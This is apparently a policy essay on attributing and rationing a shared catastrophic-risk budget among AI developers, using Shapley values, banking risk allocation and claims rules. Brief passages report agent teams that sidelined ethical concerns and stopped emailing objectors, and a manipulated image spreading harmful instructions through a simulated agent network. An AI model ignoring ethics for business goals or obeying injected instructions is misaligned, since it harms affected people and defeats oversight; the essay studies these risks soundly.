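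Models' errors also appear to be correlated when the models do not interact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas guessing would have produced 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

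These are errors on tests and forecasts, and nobody knows whether dangerous failures are equally correlated. But they make it hard to justify treating rival developers as independent just because they are different companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that models from different vendors typically share much of their training data, and treats sharing as a matter of degree. It measures the effect by dividing the actual rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent, so a ratio of 1 means independence. For the pair of copies that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, the ratio is about 2.5.

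### Experiments with several agents

The experiments on common causes compare failures that single agents also have. Others have looked for failures that do not appear until agents interact.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report a driving simulation with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one on US rules, which require drivers to move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which in their version require moving left. Either copy would have behaved correctly among drivers trained on the same rules. Together they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, while two copies without special training did so in 2 of 40. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% after eight rewrites. A test of a single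 rewrite would have missed most of this loss.

Both experiments used a model that was already old, and the driving test was set up to produce a conflict. The experiments show that such failures are possible but provide little evidence of how common they are.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison by researchers at Anthropic. They gave 12 tasks to the company's Opus 4.1 model, working either alone or as a team of agents with different roles. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten of the tasks were to write a business proposal, and were based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. The other two were to write software, one program to recommend news and another to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis.

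The teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the business proposals, the ethics gap was 2.9 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, which counted as ethical behaviour, but the gap was still 2.3 points with refusals excluded. These scores came from an AI grader, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38. The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because agents with a narrow part of the job tended to ignore ethical questions, and because other agents stopped emailing those who raised concerns.

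With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared for the proposals and the sepsis program but stayed the same for the news program. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. The size of the interaction therefore depends on the model and the task, so a regulator could not simply add a standard percentage to single-agent test results.

Tunctürk and colleagues checked whether results for single agents can predict the failure rate of a group. Three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and voted on which hazard warnings applied. From the models' separate results, the researchers calculated that the vote would fail between 3.6% and 6.2% of the time. The range based on the actual votes was 1.2% to 5.0%. The calculated range was somewhat high but not far off, which is encouraging for simple systems whose agents do not communicate, but nine chemicals are a very small sample.

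For systems whose agents do interact, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system over many rounds, in the configuration its operators will use. Even this testing does not show how much of a failure is due to interaction. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and concluded that isolating interaction effects remains an open problem. Isolating them requires a comparison with the same system without the interaction, and researchers who omit that comparison can easily mistake an ordinary failure for a multi-agent one.

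### How one party's weak protection raises another's risk

In 2003, Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal introduced interdependent security, an economic theory of risks that pass from one organisation to another. In *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022) use it to separate a firm's intrinsic risk, which comes from its own operations, from its extrinsic risk, which comes from partners that have not protected themselves. Their examples include the 2013 European horse-meat scandal, in which a supplier's fraud damaged retailers such as Tesco, and the theft of data from the US retailers Target and Home Depot, which they attribute to poor security at partner firms.

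If a firm has an intrinsic risk p and a partner passes on a risk q, and the two are independent, the firm's total risk is p + (1 − p)q. Removing its own risk would lower the total to q, a reduction of p(1 − q), which is less than p. For example, a firm with a 20% chance of a breach through its own systems and a 30% chance of one through a partner has a total risk of 44%. If it secures its own systems completely, its risk falls by only 14 percentage points, to 30%. With four such partners, the reduction would be less than 5 points. A firm therefore has less reason to reduce its own risk when its partners are risky.

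This effect is negligible for probabilities as small as those in a catastrophe budget, but it matters for ordinary breaches, which are much more frequent and could be the first step towards a catastrophe. Among AI agents, such a breach could spread quickly. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled in each step, it would take 20 steps to reach a million.

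Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan compare two ways for firms to protect themselves. Each firm can secure its own operations and its connections to partners, as a retailer does when it tests incoming products, or the firms can share the cost of removing the risk at its source. In the three-developer example, B could check everything its agents receive from A's tool, or it could help pay for A to control who sees the tool's findings. Either measure might reduce the interaction between A and B from 12 points to 6, and the total from 90 to 84. A's risk when it operates alone would still be 10 points, so a regulator that tested developers only one at a time would see no improvement.

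### Estimating situations that nobody observes

Six of the seven numbers in the three-developer example are risks that nobody can observe, such as the risk if only A operated, because all three developers operate. Even the seventh, the joint risk of all three, is hard to estimate from experience. If the true joint risk is 90 points, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.1%, and if it is 30 points, the chance is 99.7%. The chance of ten such years in a row is about 91% in the first case and 97% in the second, so a decade without a catastrophe would hardly help a regulator tell whether the developers were within a 30-point budget or at three times that level.

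The missing situations are also ambiguous, because the other parties might behave differently when one is absent. The figure of 62 points for B and C assumes that they carry on as before without A. If A's customers moved to B and C, the risk might be 75 points, and A's departure would reduce the total by 15 points instead of 28. If B and C felt less rushed without A, the risk might fall to 55. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone is a prediction about how others would respond.

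A regulator should therefore state which version of c(S) it is estimating. Holding the other developers' conduct fixed seems better for attribution, since otherwise A's share would depend on guesses about what its rivals might do. But the regulator has to include the rivals' responses to predict what would happen if A closed.

### How errors in the interactions affect the total

The joint risk of three developers is the sum of their separate risks, the three interactions between pairs, and whatever appears only when all three operate:

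c(ABC) = (10 + 20 + 30) + (12 + 0 + 12) + 6 = 90

An error in any of these terms changes the total by the same amount. If the interaction between B and C is 24 points and not 12, then c(BC) is 74 and the total is 102. That 12-point error is 13% of the estimated total but 40% of a 30-point budget. The zero for the interaction between A and C needs as much scrutiny as the other terms, because an analyst might have entered it after careful testing or because nobody tested for an interaction.

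The formula also works for overlapping risks, with negative interactions. In the example with three similar models, each pair has an interaction of 30 − 20 − 20 = −10 points, and the term for all three is 6:

60 − 30 + 6 = 36

In both examples, an analyst who studied every pair but never considered all three developers together would underestimate the total by 6 points.

The number of terms grows quickly with the number of parties. Ten developers form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of one or more. If an analyst underestimated every pair's interaction by one point, the total would be 45 points too low, more than the whole budget in the example. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so even a thousandth of a point per pair would add about 500 points, or a 5% chance of catastrophe per year. Most pairs of agents probably never interact, so a regulator or operator could save much work by first mapping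 which systems exchange data, call one another or run on the same model. Such a map would not show which developers take more risks because they are racing each other.

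## Working out each party's share of the joint risk

Suppose a regulator has estimated all seven numbers in the three-developer example and trusts them. It still needs a rule for dividing the 90 points of joint risk among A, B and C, and four common rules give four different answers:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone risk | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Risk removed if the developer stops | 28 | 50 | 48 | 126 |
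| Standalone risk, scaled to the total | 15 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 18 | 34 | 38 | 90 |

The first rule leaves out the interactions and the second counts them more than once, so neither set of shares adds up to 90.

Multiplying each standalone risk by 1.5 makes the shares add up to 90. This method is popular in finance because it is simple, according to *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025), which compares ways to divide a bank's risk. But it does not account for who takes part in the interactions. Suppose C's model did not interact with anything, and all 30 extra points came from combining A's tool with B's agents. C would create 30 points whatever the others did, but its scaled share would be 45.

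The regulator could instead scale the removal figures down to 90, which gives A 20 points, B about 36 and C about 34. These shares reflect the interactions, but the method fails when risks overlap. In the earlier example, where two equivalent models create a 10-point risk, both removal figures are zero, so scaling them cannot produce 10. Scaringi and Bianchetti warn that the scaled shares are unstable even when the removal figures are small but not zero.

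### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 that avoids both problems. Imagine that the developers start operating one at a time, and charge each with the risk it adds when it arrives. The charge depends on the order of arrival, so take the average over every possible order. Three developers can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
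|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 32 | 48 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 22 | 20 | 48 |
| B, C, A | 28 | 20 | 42 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 28 | 32 | 30 |
| **Average** | **18** | **34** | **38** |

The additions in each order sum to 90, so the averages do too.

A quicker way to get the same result is to assign each developer its standalone risk plus an equal part of every interaction it takes part in. A has 10 points of its own, half of the 12 it shares with B, and a third of the 6 that need all three developers, which makes 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. For the two equivalent models, each developer's share is 5 points instead of zero. *Shapley values*, an essay about crediting people for joint results, gives a larger example of this kind. Ten groups each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and one release is enough to cause all the harm. No single group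 makes any difference to the total, but each is assigned a tenth of it.

The general formula for n parties is:

share of i = sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [c(S and i) − c(S)]

Here |S| is the number of parties in S, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 3! is 6. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parties in S arrive before i. For A, the terms are ⅓ × 10 for arriving first, ⅙ × 22 for arriving second after B, ⅙ × 10 for arriving second after C, and ⅓ × 28 for arriving last. The sum is again 18.

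The regulator can use this rule to settle the case in which B had a share of 10 points, created exactly 10 on its own and created another 5 together with A's tool. B is responsible for 12.5 points, so it has exceeded its share.

### The four conditions

Averaging over imaginary orders of arrival may seem arbitrary, since the developers did not arrive in all those orders. The main argument for it is a theorem. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, which Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, state for games in general. For risk they mean the following:

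- Efficiency: the shares add up to the joint risk.
- Symmetry: two developers that would add the same risk to every group of others have equal shares, whatever their size, wealth or intentions.
- Dummy player: a developer that adds no risk to any group has a share of zero.
- Linearity: if the regulator adds two risk functions together, each developer's shares add up in the same way. Its share of expected harm from cyberattacks plus its share of expected harm from accidents equals its share of the combined harm.

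Linearity is useful when experts disagree. Suppose half of them estimate the interaction between B and C at 12 points and the other half at 24. The shares are 18, 34 and 38 on the lower estimate, and 18, 40 and 44 on the higher one. The regulator can average the shares to get 18, 37 and 41, the same result as averaging the estimates before dividing the risk. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) describes this as a major strength of the method, because financial supervisors are rarely sure which model of risk is correct.

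Anyone who accepts the seven numbers and all four conditions has to accept the shares of 18, 34 and 38. A developer that dislikes its share therefore has to dispute an estimate or a condition, and symmetry is the easiest condition to dispute.

### Shares based on the level of activity

The Shapley value treats each developer as either operating or not, but a developer can also serve half as many customers, just as a trading desk can halve its positions. Financial firms therefore often use Euler allocation, which takes the rate at which total risk rises as one party expands slightly and multiplies that rate by the party's current level of activity.

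Euler shares add up to the total only if doubling everyone's activity exactly doubles the risk. (The mathematician Leonhard Euler proved the theorem behind this.) Tsanakas (2009), in *To split or not to split*, points out that many measures of financial risk do not have this property, and the three-developer example does not have it either. Let a, b and c be the developers' levels of activity, from 0 for none to 1 for the present level. Assume that each developer's own risk is proportional to its activity, and that each interaction is proportional to the activity of everyone involved:

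risk = 10a + 20b + 30c + 12ab + 12bc + 6abc

If all three operate at the same level t, this becomes:

risk = 60t + 24t² + 6t³

At half the present level the risk is 36.75 points, so doubling activity from there multiplies the risk by about 2.4. At the present level, risk rises by 28 points per unit of A's activity (10 + 12 + 6), 50 per unit of B's and 48 per unit of C's. These Euler shares add up to 126. They match the removal figures because the risk formula is linear in each developer's own activity.

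Aumann-Shapley allocation, named after Robert Aumann and Shapley, makes the shares add up to the total. It averages each party's rate as everyone grows from zero to their present level at the same pace, rather than using only the rate at the present level. When everyone is at a fraction t of their present level, A's rate is 10 + 12t + 6t². Between 0 and 1, the average of t is ½ and the average of t² is ⅓, so A's share is 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. The same calculation gives 34 for B and 38 for C, and the shares again add up to 90.

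Aumann-Shapley gives the same shares as the Shapley value here only because of how the formula treats interactions. Suppose the interaction between A and B grew with A's activity and with the square of B's, perhaps because B's agents also help one another. If the interaction were still 12 points at the present level, the Shapley value would still assign 6 to each, but Aumann-Shapley would assign 4 to A and 8 to B, which arguably describes the situation better. But the regulator would have to know the risk at every intermediate level of activity, and the seven numbers needed for the Shapley value were already hard to estimate. It would also have to decide whether to measure activity by users, computing power or the number of agents.

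Risk may also jump, for example when a model becomes able to complete an attack without help, and it has no rate of change at that point. *RiskTrace* (Sui and Tang, 2026) shows how often such problems arise in finance, using eleven sets of rules for calculating the capital and collateral that banks, traders and insurers must hold. Euler shares failed to add up in seven of them. Averaging along a path worked in ten and the Shapley value in all eleven, although in some cases only for a limited range of portfolios.

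In one of their examples, a portfolio of two trades requires 6 units of capital, but even an empty portfolio requires 2. The Euler shares, 3 and 2, add up to 5, which is neither the full 6 nor the 4 units that the trades add. The Shapley shares, 2.5 and 1.5, add up to 4 and leave the fixed 2 units undivided. A regulator that included background risk, such as that from foreign developers, in every c(S) would have a similar remainder. Its own developers' shares would cover only the risk they add, and it would have to count the rest against a reserve.

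### Trading desks

A bank must hold capital against losses, and it usually needs less for all its desks together than the desks would need separately, because they rarely all lose money at once. In *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, Denault (2001) asked how to share that saving fairly and concluded that the Aumann-Shapley value was coherent and practical. Denault required that no group of desks should gain by withdrawing, fully or in part (Boonen, De Waegenaere and Norde, 2019).

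In the example, by contrast, the developers' interactions add risk, so there is no saving to share and every developer's Shapley share is higher than its standalone risk. A could fairly complain that it is assigned 18 points when it would create only 10 alone. This complaint is relevant to whether A would stay in a voluntary scheme, which is what the core tests.

Scaringi and Bianchetti tested the methods on a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of financial instruments, organised into 4 large desks, 12 smaller ones and 24 smaller still. The desk with the largest standalone risk received the largest share under proportional scaling. But removing that desk would hardly have changed the bank's total risk, because its positions offset losses elsewhere, so its Shapley share was smaller.

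In the same test, by the paper's count, exact Shapley values required 32 risk calculations for 4 desks, 24,576 for 12 and about 201 million for 24. For the 24 desks, the paper used 5,000 randomly chosen orders, each paired with its reverse, instead of all of them. The resulting error was too small to see on the paper's charts. The paper concluded that the Shapley value was the best compromise between accuracy, simplicity and amount of computation.

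A trading desk that offsets other desks' losses can have a negative share of the risk, and so could an AI developer. Suppose developer A creates 10 points of risk alone, and developer D, which makes defensive software, creates 1 point alone. If D's software protects the targets of A's tool, the two might create only 5 points together. The Shapley value is then 7 for A and −2 for D. Scaringi and Bianchetti suggest two fixes for banks that cannot use negative shares. One sets D's share to zero and rescales the rest, which leaves A with all 5 points. The other drops the minus sign before rescaling, which gives D about 1.1 points. This second fix would be perverse for a risk budget, because it counts D's protective effect as added risk. Leaving D's share negative seems better, because it gives D credit for reducing the joint risk.

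### Banks and systemic risk

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors wanted to know how much each bank contributed to the risk of the whole system collapsing. Tarashev and colleagues describe a problem much like an AI regulator's, in which the goal is set for the whole system but the rules apply to one institution at a time. They measured systemic risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases and used the Shapley value to divide it among the banks.

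Large banks had a larger share of the risk than their size alone would suggest. In one model system, a large bank was roughly five times the size of a small one but had about eighteen times its share of the risk. Tarashev and colleagues also analysed 20 real institutions, using data from the end of 2007. The largest institution had the largest share, but the one with the fourth-largest share was among the smallest and had the least exposure to shared causes of loss. It ranked so high because it was likelier to default. If AI developers are similar, dividing risk by revenue or computing power would be a poor substitute for analysing how the risks combine. Tarashev and colleagues also suggest sorting institutions into a few broad bands because the exact shares are uncertain, and an AI regulator would have even more reason to do so.

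Their results on common causes do not apply to every risk budget. In a model system of 20 equal banks, ten banks' combined share rose from 44% to 60% as their exposure to a common cause of loss increased, because simultaneous failures make the worst losses larger. A budget that counts only the probability of a catastrophe can instead give developers smaller shares when they have a common cause of failure. In the earlier example of three developers that use the same flawed software library, each one's Shapley share is a third of the 40-point total, or about 13.3 points. If one replaced the library with its own equally dangerous code, its share would rise to 20. A regulator that worries about several developers failing at once should therefore divide expected harm or the size of the worst losses, not the probability of a catastrophe.

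In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) applied the Shapley value to AI agents in simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network. Some of the simulations ended in an extreme event, such as a burst of market volatility. They treated every action by every agent as a separate party. To score each action's contribution, they reran the simulation with different sets of actions replaced by safe ones that experts had chosen. They then added up the scores for each agent's actions and found that a few agents typically accounted for most of the risk.

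Even four agents acting five times each produce 20 actions, which can form about a million groups. In tests of that size, random sampling with 1,000 samples had a similarity score above 0.99 out of 1 when compared with the exact answer. With 10 samples, the score was as low as 0.66 for one model. Sampling works well here because a simulation can be rerun with an action changed. For real developers, the main difficulty is estimating c(S) for a group that has never existed, and sampling only reduces the number of groups that need an estimate.

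### Equal division and fault

The Shapley value divides the 12-point interaction equally between A and B, whatever either did to prevent it. If A checks every customer carefully and B lets its agents run unsupervised, many people would hold B responsible for most of the 12 points. The usual defence of the equal split is that all 12 points disappear if either developer stops, so the joint risk function gives no reason to favour one over the other. This is true, but only because the function contains no information about how careful each developer was.

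The same dispute arises over loans between banks. If a borrower fails, the bank that lent to it may fail too. In *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, Drehmann and Tarashev (2011) compare two ways to attribute the extra risk. One assigns it to the lender, whose own creditors lose money. The other, a Shapley value that they adapted to networks of banks, splits it equally between lender and borrower.

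Both methods were tested on a model system of nine equal-sized banks. When one central bank borrowed from four of the others, the expected loss in a crisis rose from 4.01% to 4.95% of the size of the system. The equal split assigned about half of this increase to the borrower and the rest to the four lenders, which brought the borrower's share of the total to 0.90% and each lender's to 0.56%. Under the other method, the borrower's share was 0.64%, slightly below each lender's 0.66%, although only the borrower's failure could spread. The contrast was sharpest for a clearing house that only passed money between banks, which had a share of zero under one method and 0.22% under the other.

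Both methods are Shapley values, but they define c(S), the risk of a smaller group, differently. The method that charges the lender keeps each bank's losses at their level when every bank is present, so removing a borrower does not make its lender safer. The equal split recalculates the losses without the missing bank. Two regulators could both adopt the Shapley value and still disagree about who is responsible because they estimated different versions of c(S).

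Estimates of each party's share can also be more sensitive to assumptions than estimates of the total. Drehmann and Tarashev analysed 20 large banks without knowing exactly who had lent to whom, so they tried two plausible patterns of lending. Total risk was almost the same under both, at 4.3% and 4.4%, but one bank's share was 0.15% under the first and 0.25% under the second. A regulator may estimate the joint risk of AI developers well but still misjudge individual developers' shares.

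One way to bring fault into the calculation is to give up symmetry. Garratt, Webber and Willison, in *Using Shapley’s asymmetric power index to measure banks’ contributions to systemic risk*, use a generalised Shapley value in which the order of the banks matters. A regulator could similarly give the order in which B arrives after A twice the weight of the reverse order. B would then bear 8 of the 12 points and A would bear 4. The shares would still add up to 12, but the regulator would have to justify to B why the weight is two rather than three.

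The other way is to change what c(S) measures. Tang and colleagues replaced missing actions with safe ones, and a regulator could similarly assume that everyone outside S meets a required safety standard, rather than that they don't operate at all. Suppose A already meets the standard, and the interaction would fall from 12 points to 4 if B supervised its agents properly. B therefore bears all 8 avoidable points. The regulator divides the other 4 equally, so A bears 2 points in total and B bears 10.

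This seems better than choosing weights, because the regulator has to name the precaution that B failed to take. But it requires a standard that assigns each precaution to one party, perhaps the one that can take it more cheaply. Either A or B could halve their interaction with the precautions described earlier, so without such a standard each can blame the other.

### When the other parties' choices are fixed

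Suppose B and C are already operating and will continue regardless, and A applies for a licence. Admitting A would add 28 points of risk, although A's Shapley share would be only 18. A regulator with 20 points left in its budget would admit A if it relied on the Shapley value, and would then exceed the budget by 8 points.

A regulator can make the same mistake when deciding whom to stop. C has the largest Shapley share, 38 points to B's 34. But stopping B would remove 50 points of risk, and stopping C 48, so a regulator that wants the greatest reduction and expects the others to carry on unchanged should stop B. The rankings differ because Shapley shares average over every order of arrival, including situations that are no longer possible, such as A operating before anyone else.

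The essay *Shapley values* argues for using the averages in decisions anyway. Suppose twenty people can each either join a project or work alone. The project is worth 100 units but needs all twenty of them, while each person working alone produces 10. If each person considers only the difference they would make, all twenty join, because the project would lose all 100 units without any one of them. Working separately, they would have produced 200. Using the Shapley value to decide avoids this, because each person's share of the project is only 5, less than the 10 they would produce alone.

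The argument applies only while everyone can still choose. If nineteen people have already joined and cannot leave, the last person can add 100 units by joining or 10 by working alone. Someone who followed the Shapley value would work alone, wasting 90 units. It would be reasonable to use Shapley shares at the start of a budget period, when all developers can still change their plans, and removal figures for decisions about one developer when the others are committed.

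Equal division also weakens the incentive to take precautions. If A cuts its interaction with B by 6 points, its Shapley share falls by only 3, because the other 3 come off B's share. If each developer would pay $1 million to lower its share by one point, A would spend up to $3 million on a precaution that is worth $6 million to the two companies together. B should be willing to pay the rest, but the two companies would have to agree on a contract.

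### Splitting a firm changes its share

A company can change its Shapley share by reorganising, even if its products stay the same. For example, A could split into two units, A1 and A2, when only the 12-point interaction between A and B is being divided.

| How A is organised | A's total | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 6 | 6 |
| Two units, either of which is enough to create the 12 points with B | 4 | 8 |
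| Two units, both of which are needed along with B | 8 | 4 |

If either of A's units is enough, the one that arrives second adds nothing, while B is always needed. Each unit therefore receives 2 points and B receives 8. If both units and B are needed, each receives 4, and A's total rises from 4 to 8. The difference grows with the number of units. With five units, A's total would be 2 points if any one is enough and 10 if all are needed.

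The split would also affect the 6 points that need all three developers. In the full example, A's share would fall from 18 points to 15 if either unit is enough and rise to 21 if both are needed, while the joint risk would stay at 90. A developer whose tool works equally well when either unit holds it would therefore have a reason to split, and B's and C's shares would rise as a result.

Merging or splitting parties can also change their shares. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with three players, in which any two can produce a value of 1 but one alone produces nothing. Each player's share is ⅓, but if two of them merge, their combined share rises from ⅔ to 1. In an example from *Shapley values*, an Indian state government vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as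 one party, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

Splitting A into units doesn't always change its total share. If A1 creates 6 points with B, and A2 creates a separate 6 points with B, each unit's share is 3 and A's total is still 6. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that merging never changes the combined share when the risk is the variance of a sum, a common measure of how much an investment's returns fluctuate. Aumann-Shapley shares also stay the same if the units only divide up A's activity and the risk depends on the total amount of activity. A regulator can't count on either condition for AI, where one copy of a dangerous tool may be as useful to an attacker as two.

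The simplest protection is to treat all units under common control as a single party. The regulator would divide the risk among owners, and each owner could divide its share among its units. Scaringi and Bianchetti describe similar schemes for banks with several layers of desks. This protection requires the regulator to know who controls each unit, and it does not help when a company sells a unit to an independent buyer.

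Tsanakas identifies a further problem when risk grows faster than size. If the regulator measures each portfolio separately, the measured total falls every time an owner divides a portfolio, and in theory the owner could gain by dividing it forever. AI developers would have the same incentive to split up if a regulator tested them only one at a time. A, B and C would have a tested risk of 90 points as divisions of one company but a total of 60 as three separate companies, although the danger to the public would be the same.

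## Rationing the budget when the parties ask for more than it holds

The Shapley value attributes 18 points of risk to A, 34 to B and 38 to C, but the budget is only 30 points. If each developer asks to keep creating the risk attributed to it, the requests exceed the budget by 60 points. Economists call this a claims problem. Barry O'Neill first formalized these problems in 1982. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys the work that followed, which mostly uses the language of creditors and a bankrupt estate. A claims rule must divide the whole amount available, and it may not give anyone less than zero or more than they claimed.

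### Four ways to divide 30 points

| Rule | A (claims 18) | B (claims 34) | C (claims 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| Equal awards | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| Talmud | 9 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The proportional rule multiplies every claim by the same fraction, here 30/90. The equal awards rule gives each developer the same amount, except that no developer receives more than it claimed. All three claims are above 10, so each developer receives 10.

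The equal losses rule subtracts the same amount from every claim but never reduces a claim below zero. The developers have to give up 60 points in total, which would be 20 each, but A claims only 18. A therefore receives nothing, and B and C each give up 21.

Under the Talmud rule, if the budget is less than half of the total claims, the regulator applies the equal awards rule to half of each claim. If the budget is larger, each party receives half its claim, and the regulator divides the remainder by applying the equal losses rule to the other halves. The half-claims here are 9, 17 and 19, which add up to 45. The budget of 30 is smaller, so the equal awards rule applies. A receives its half-claim of 9, and B and C share the other 21 equally.

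The rule comes from a puzzle in the Talmud about a man who died owing 100, 200 and 300 to three widows. If he left 100, they share it equally. If he left 200, they receive 50, 75 and 75, and if he left 300, they receive 50, 100 and 150. According to *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, commentators argued for some 1,500 years about what method could produce all three answers. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud*, found the method in another Talmudic principle, which divides equally whatever two people both claim.

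We can check the principle on any pair of developers. A and B together receive 19.5 points. A claims only 18, so it concedes 1.5 to B, while B claims all 19.5 and concedes nothing. They split the 18 contested points equally, so A gets 9 and B gets 10.5, including the 1.5 that A conceded. Aumann and Maschler showed that only one division of an estate satisfies this principle for every pair.

### What each rule guarantees

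The choice between equal awards and equal losses can depend on how someone describes the task. Sharing the 30 points equally gives A 10 points, while sharing the 60-point cut equally gives A none. Under the proportional and Talmud rules, the result is the same whether the regulator divides the permitted risk or the cut, a property Thomson calls self-duality. This is useful in a negotiation because nobody can gain by changing the description.

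Rules can also be tested by shrinking the budget. In an earlier example, unexpected risk from a foreign developer forced the regulator to reduce the budget from 30 points to 20. The regulator could divide the smaller budget using the original claims, or it could treat the shares it had already granted as the new claims. Under the proportional rule, both methods give A 4 points. Under the Talmud rule, A receives about 6.7 points if the regulator uses the original claims and 5.7 if it uses the granted shares, so A and its rivals would argue about the method. Only the proportional rule both passes a test of this kind and is self-dual, a result that *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) traces to work by Peyton Young in 1988.

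Some rules protect small claims. One proposed minimum is each party's claim, or the whole budget if that is smaller, divided by the number of parties. For A, this is 18 ÷ 3 = 6 points. The equal losses rule fails to provide this minimum, and the proportional rule provides it here but not in every case. Only the Talmud rule provides it, is self-dual, and keeps the other parties' shares the same when one party takes its share and leaves.

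The equal awards rule gives stronger protection. A developer that claimed 10 points or less would receive its whole claim, because the budget could cover three claims of that size. It is the only rule that guarantees this and also gives the same answer by either method when the budget shrinks.

It also gives companies a reason to split up. If A split into two units claiming 9 points each, each of the four parties would receive 7.5 points, and A's total would rise from 10 to 15. Under the Talmud rule, B could raise its share from 10.5 to 15 in the same way. The equal losses rule rewards mergers instead. A and B receive a total of 13 points separately, but would receive 22 as one company claiming 52. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) recounts O'Neill's proof that, under some mild conditions, only the proportional rule never rewards splitting or merging.

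This is a good reason to prefer the proportional rule when ownership is hard to trace, but the rule protects against company splitting only in the rationing step. The Shapley shares used as claims can change when a company splits, and the proportional rule then carries that change into the allocations.

All four rules also give every developer a reason to exaggerate its claim, because claiming more never reduces its share and often increases it.

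### What makes a claim legitimate

The rules start from claims that are already set. If attributed risk is the claim, a developer's right to create risk depends on how much it already creates. The best argument for this is that it causes the least disruption. Large operations have more customers and staff who rely on them, and an equal percentage cut seems to demand the same relative effort from everyone. The regulator also needs no information beyond the attribution it has already made.

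But it rewards careless developers. Suppose two developers share a budget of 20 points of risk and sell the same service to the same number of customers. One tests its models thoroughly and creates 10 points of risk, while the other doesn't and creates 30.

| Rule | Careful developer (claims 10) | Careless developer (claims 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 | 15 |
| Equal awards | 10 | 10 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 20 |
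| Talmud | 5 | 15 |

Under three of the four rules, the careless developer receives at least three times as much as the careful one. The careful developer will also find the proportional cut harder to make, because it has probably already taken the easiest precautions. If developers expect the regulator to measure their risk next year, they have a reason to postpone safety work until afterwards.

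A regulator can avoid this by basing each claim on activity, multiplying the developer's number of customers, or some other measure of size, by a standard rate of risk. If the standard is the rate the careful developer achieved, each developer claims 10 points. The claims then add up to exactly 20, and every rule gives each developer 10.

Past investment is another possible basis for dividing the budget. A company that spent billions while its activities were legal has some grounds to object if a new rule suddenly makes that investment worthless, and investors may avoid the industry if governments do this often. The argument is strongest for a transition period and weak for a permanent entitlement, especially when the company's own leaders warned of the danger while it was investing.

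The argument for rationing by public benefit is that the budget is above zero because people want what the developers produce, so each point of risk should go to the developer that can do the most good with it. This is probably the strongest principle on paper, but it is the hardest to apply, because every developer will say its products are the most valuable, and the regulator would have to compare medicines with software and entertainment.

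Equal standing rests on the idea that nobody has a prior right to expose the public to a catastrophe, so no developer can earn a larger right by starting earlier or growing faster. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) connects equal awards with the principle of equality before the law in Maimonides' code, and proportional division with Aristotle. Equal standing needs hardly any data, but someone still has to decide whether to give equal shares to companies, countries or customers, and each choice would divide the budget very differently.

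Finally, a developer could earn a larger share through safety work it has already done. This rewards the behaviour the regulator wants and compensates companies for costs their rivals avoided. But the regulator might reward a company for buying a particular safeguard when a cheaper measure would have reduced risk as much.

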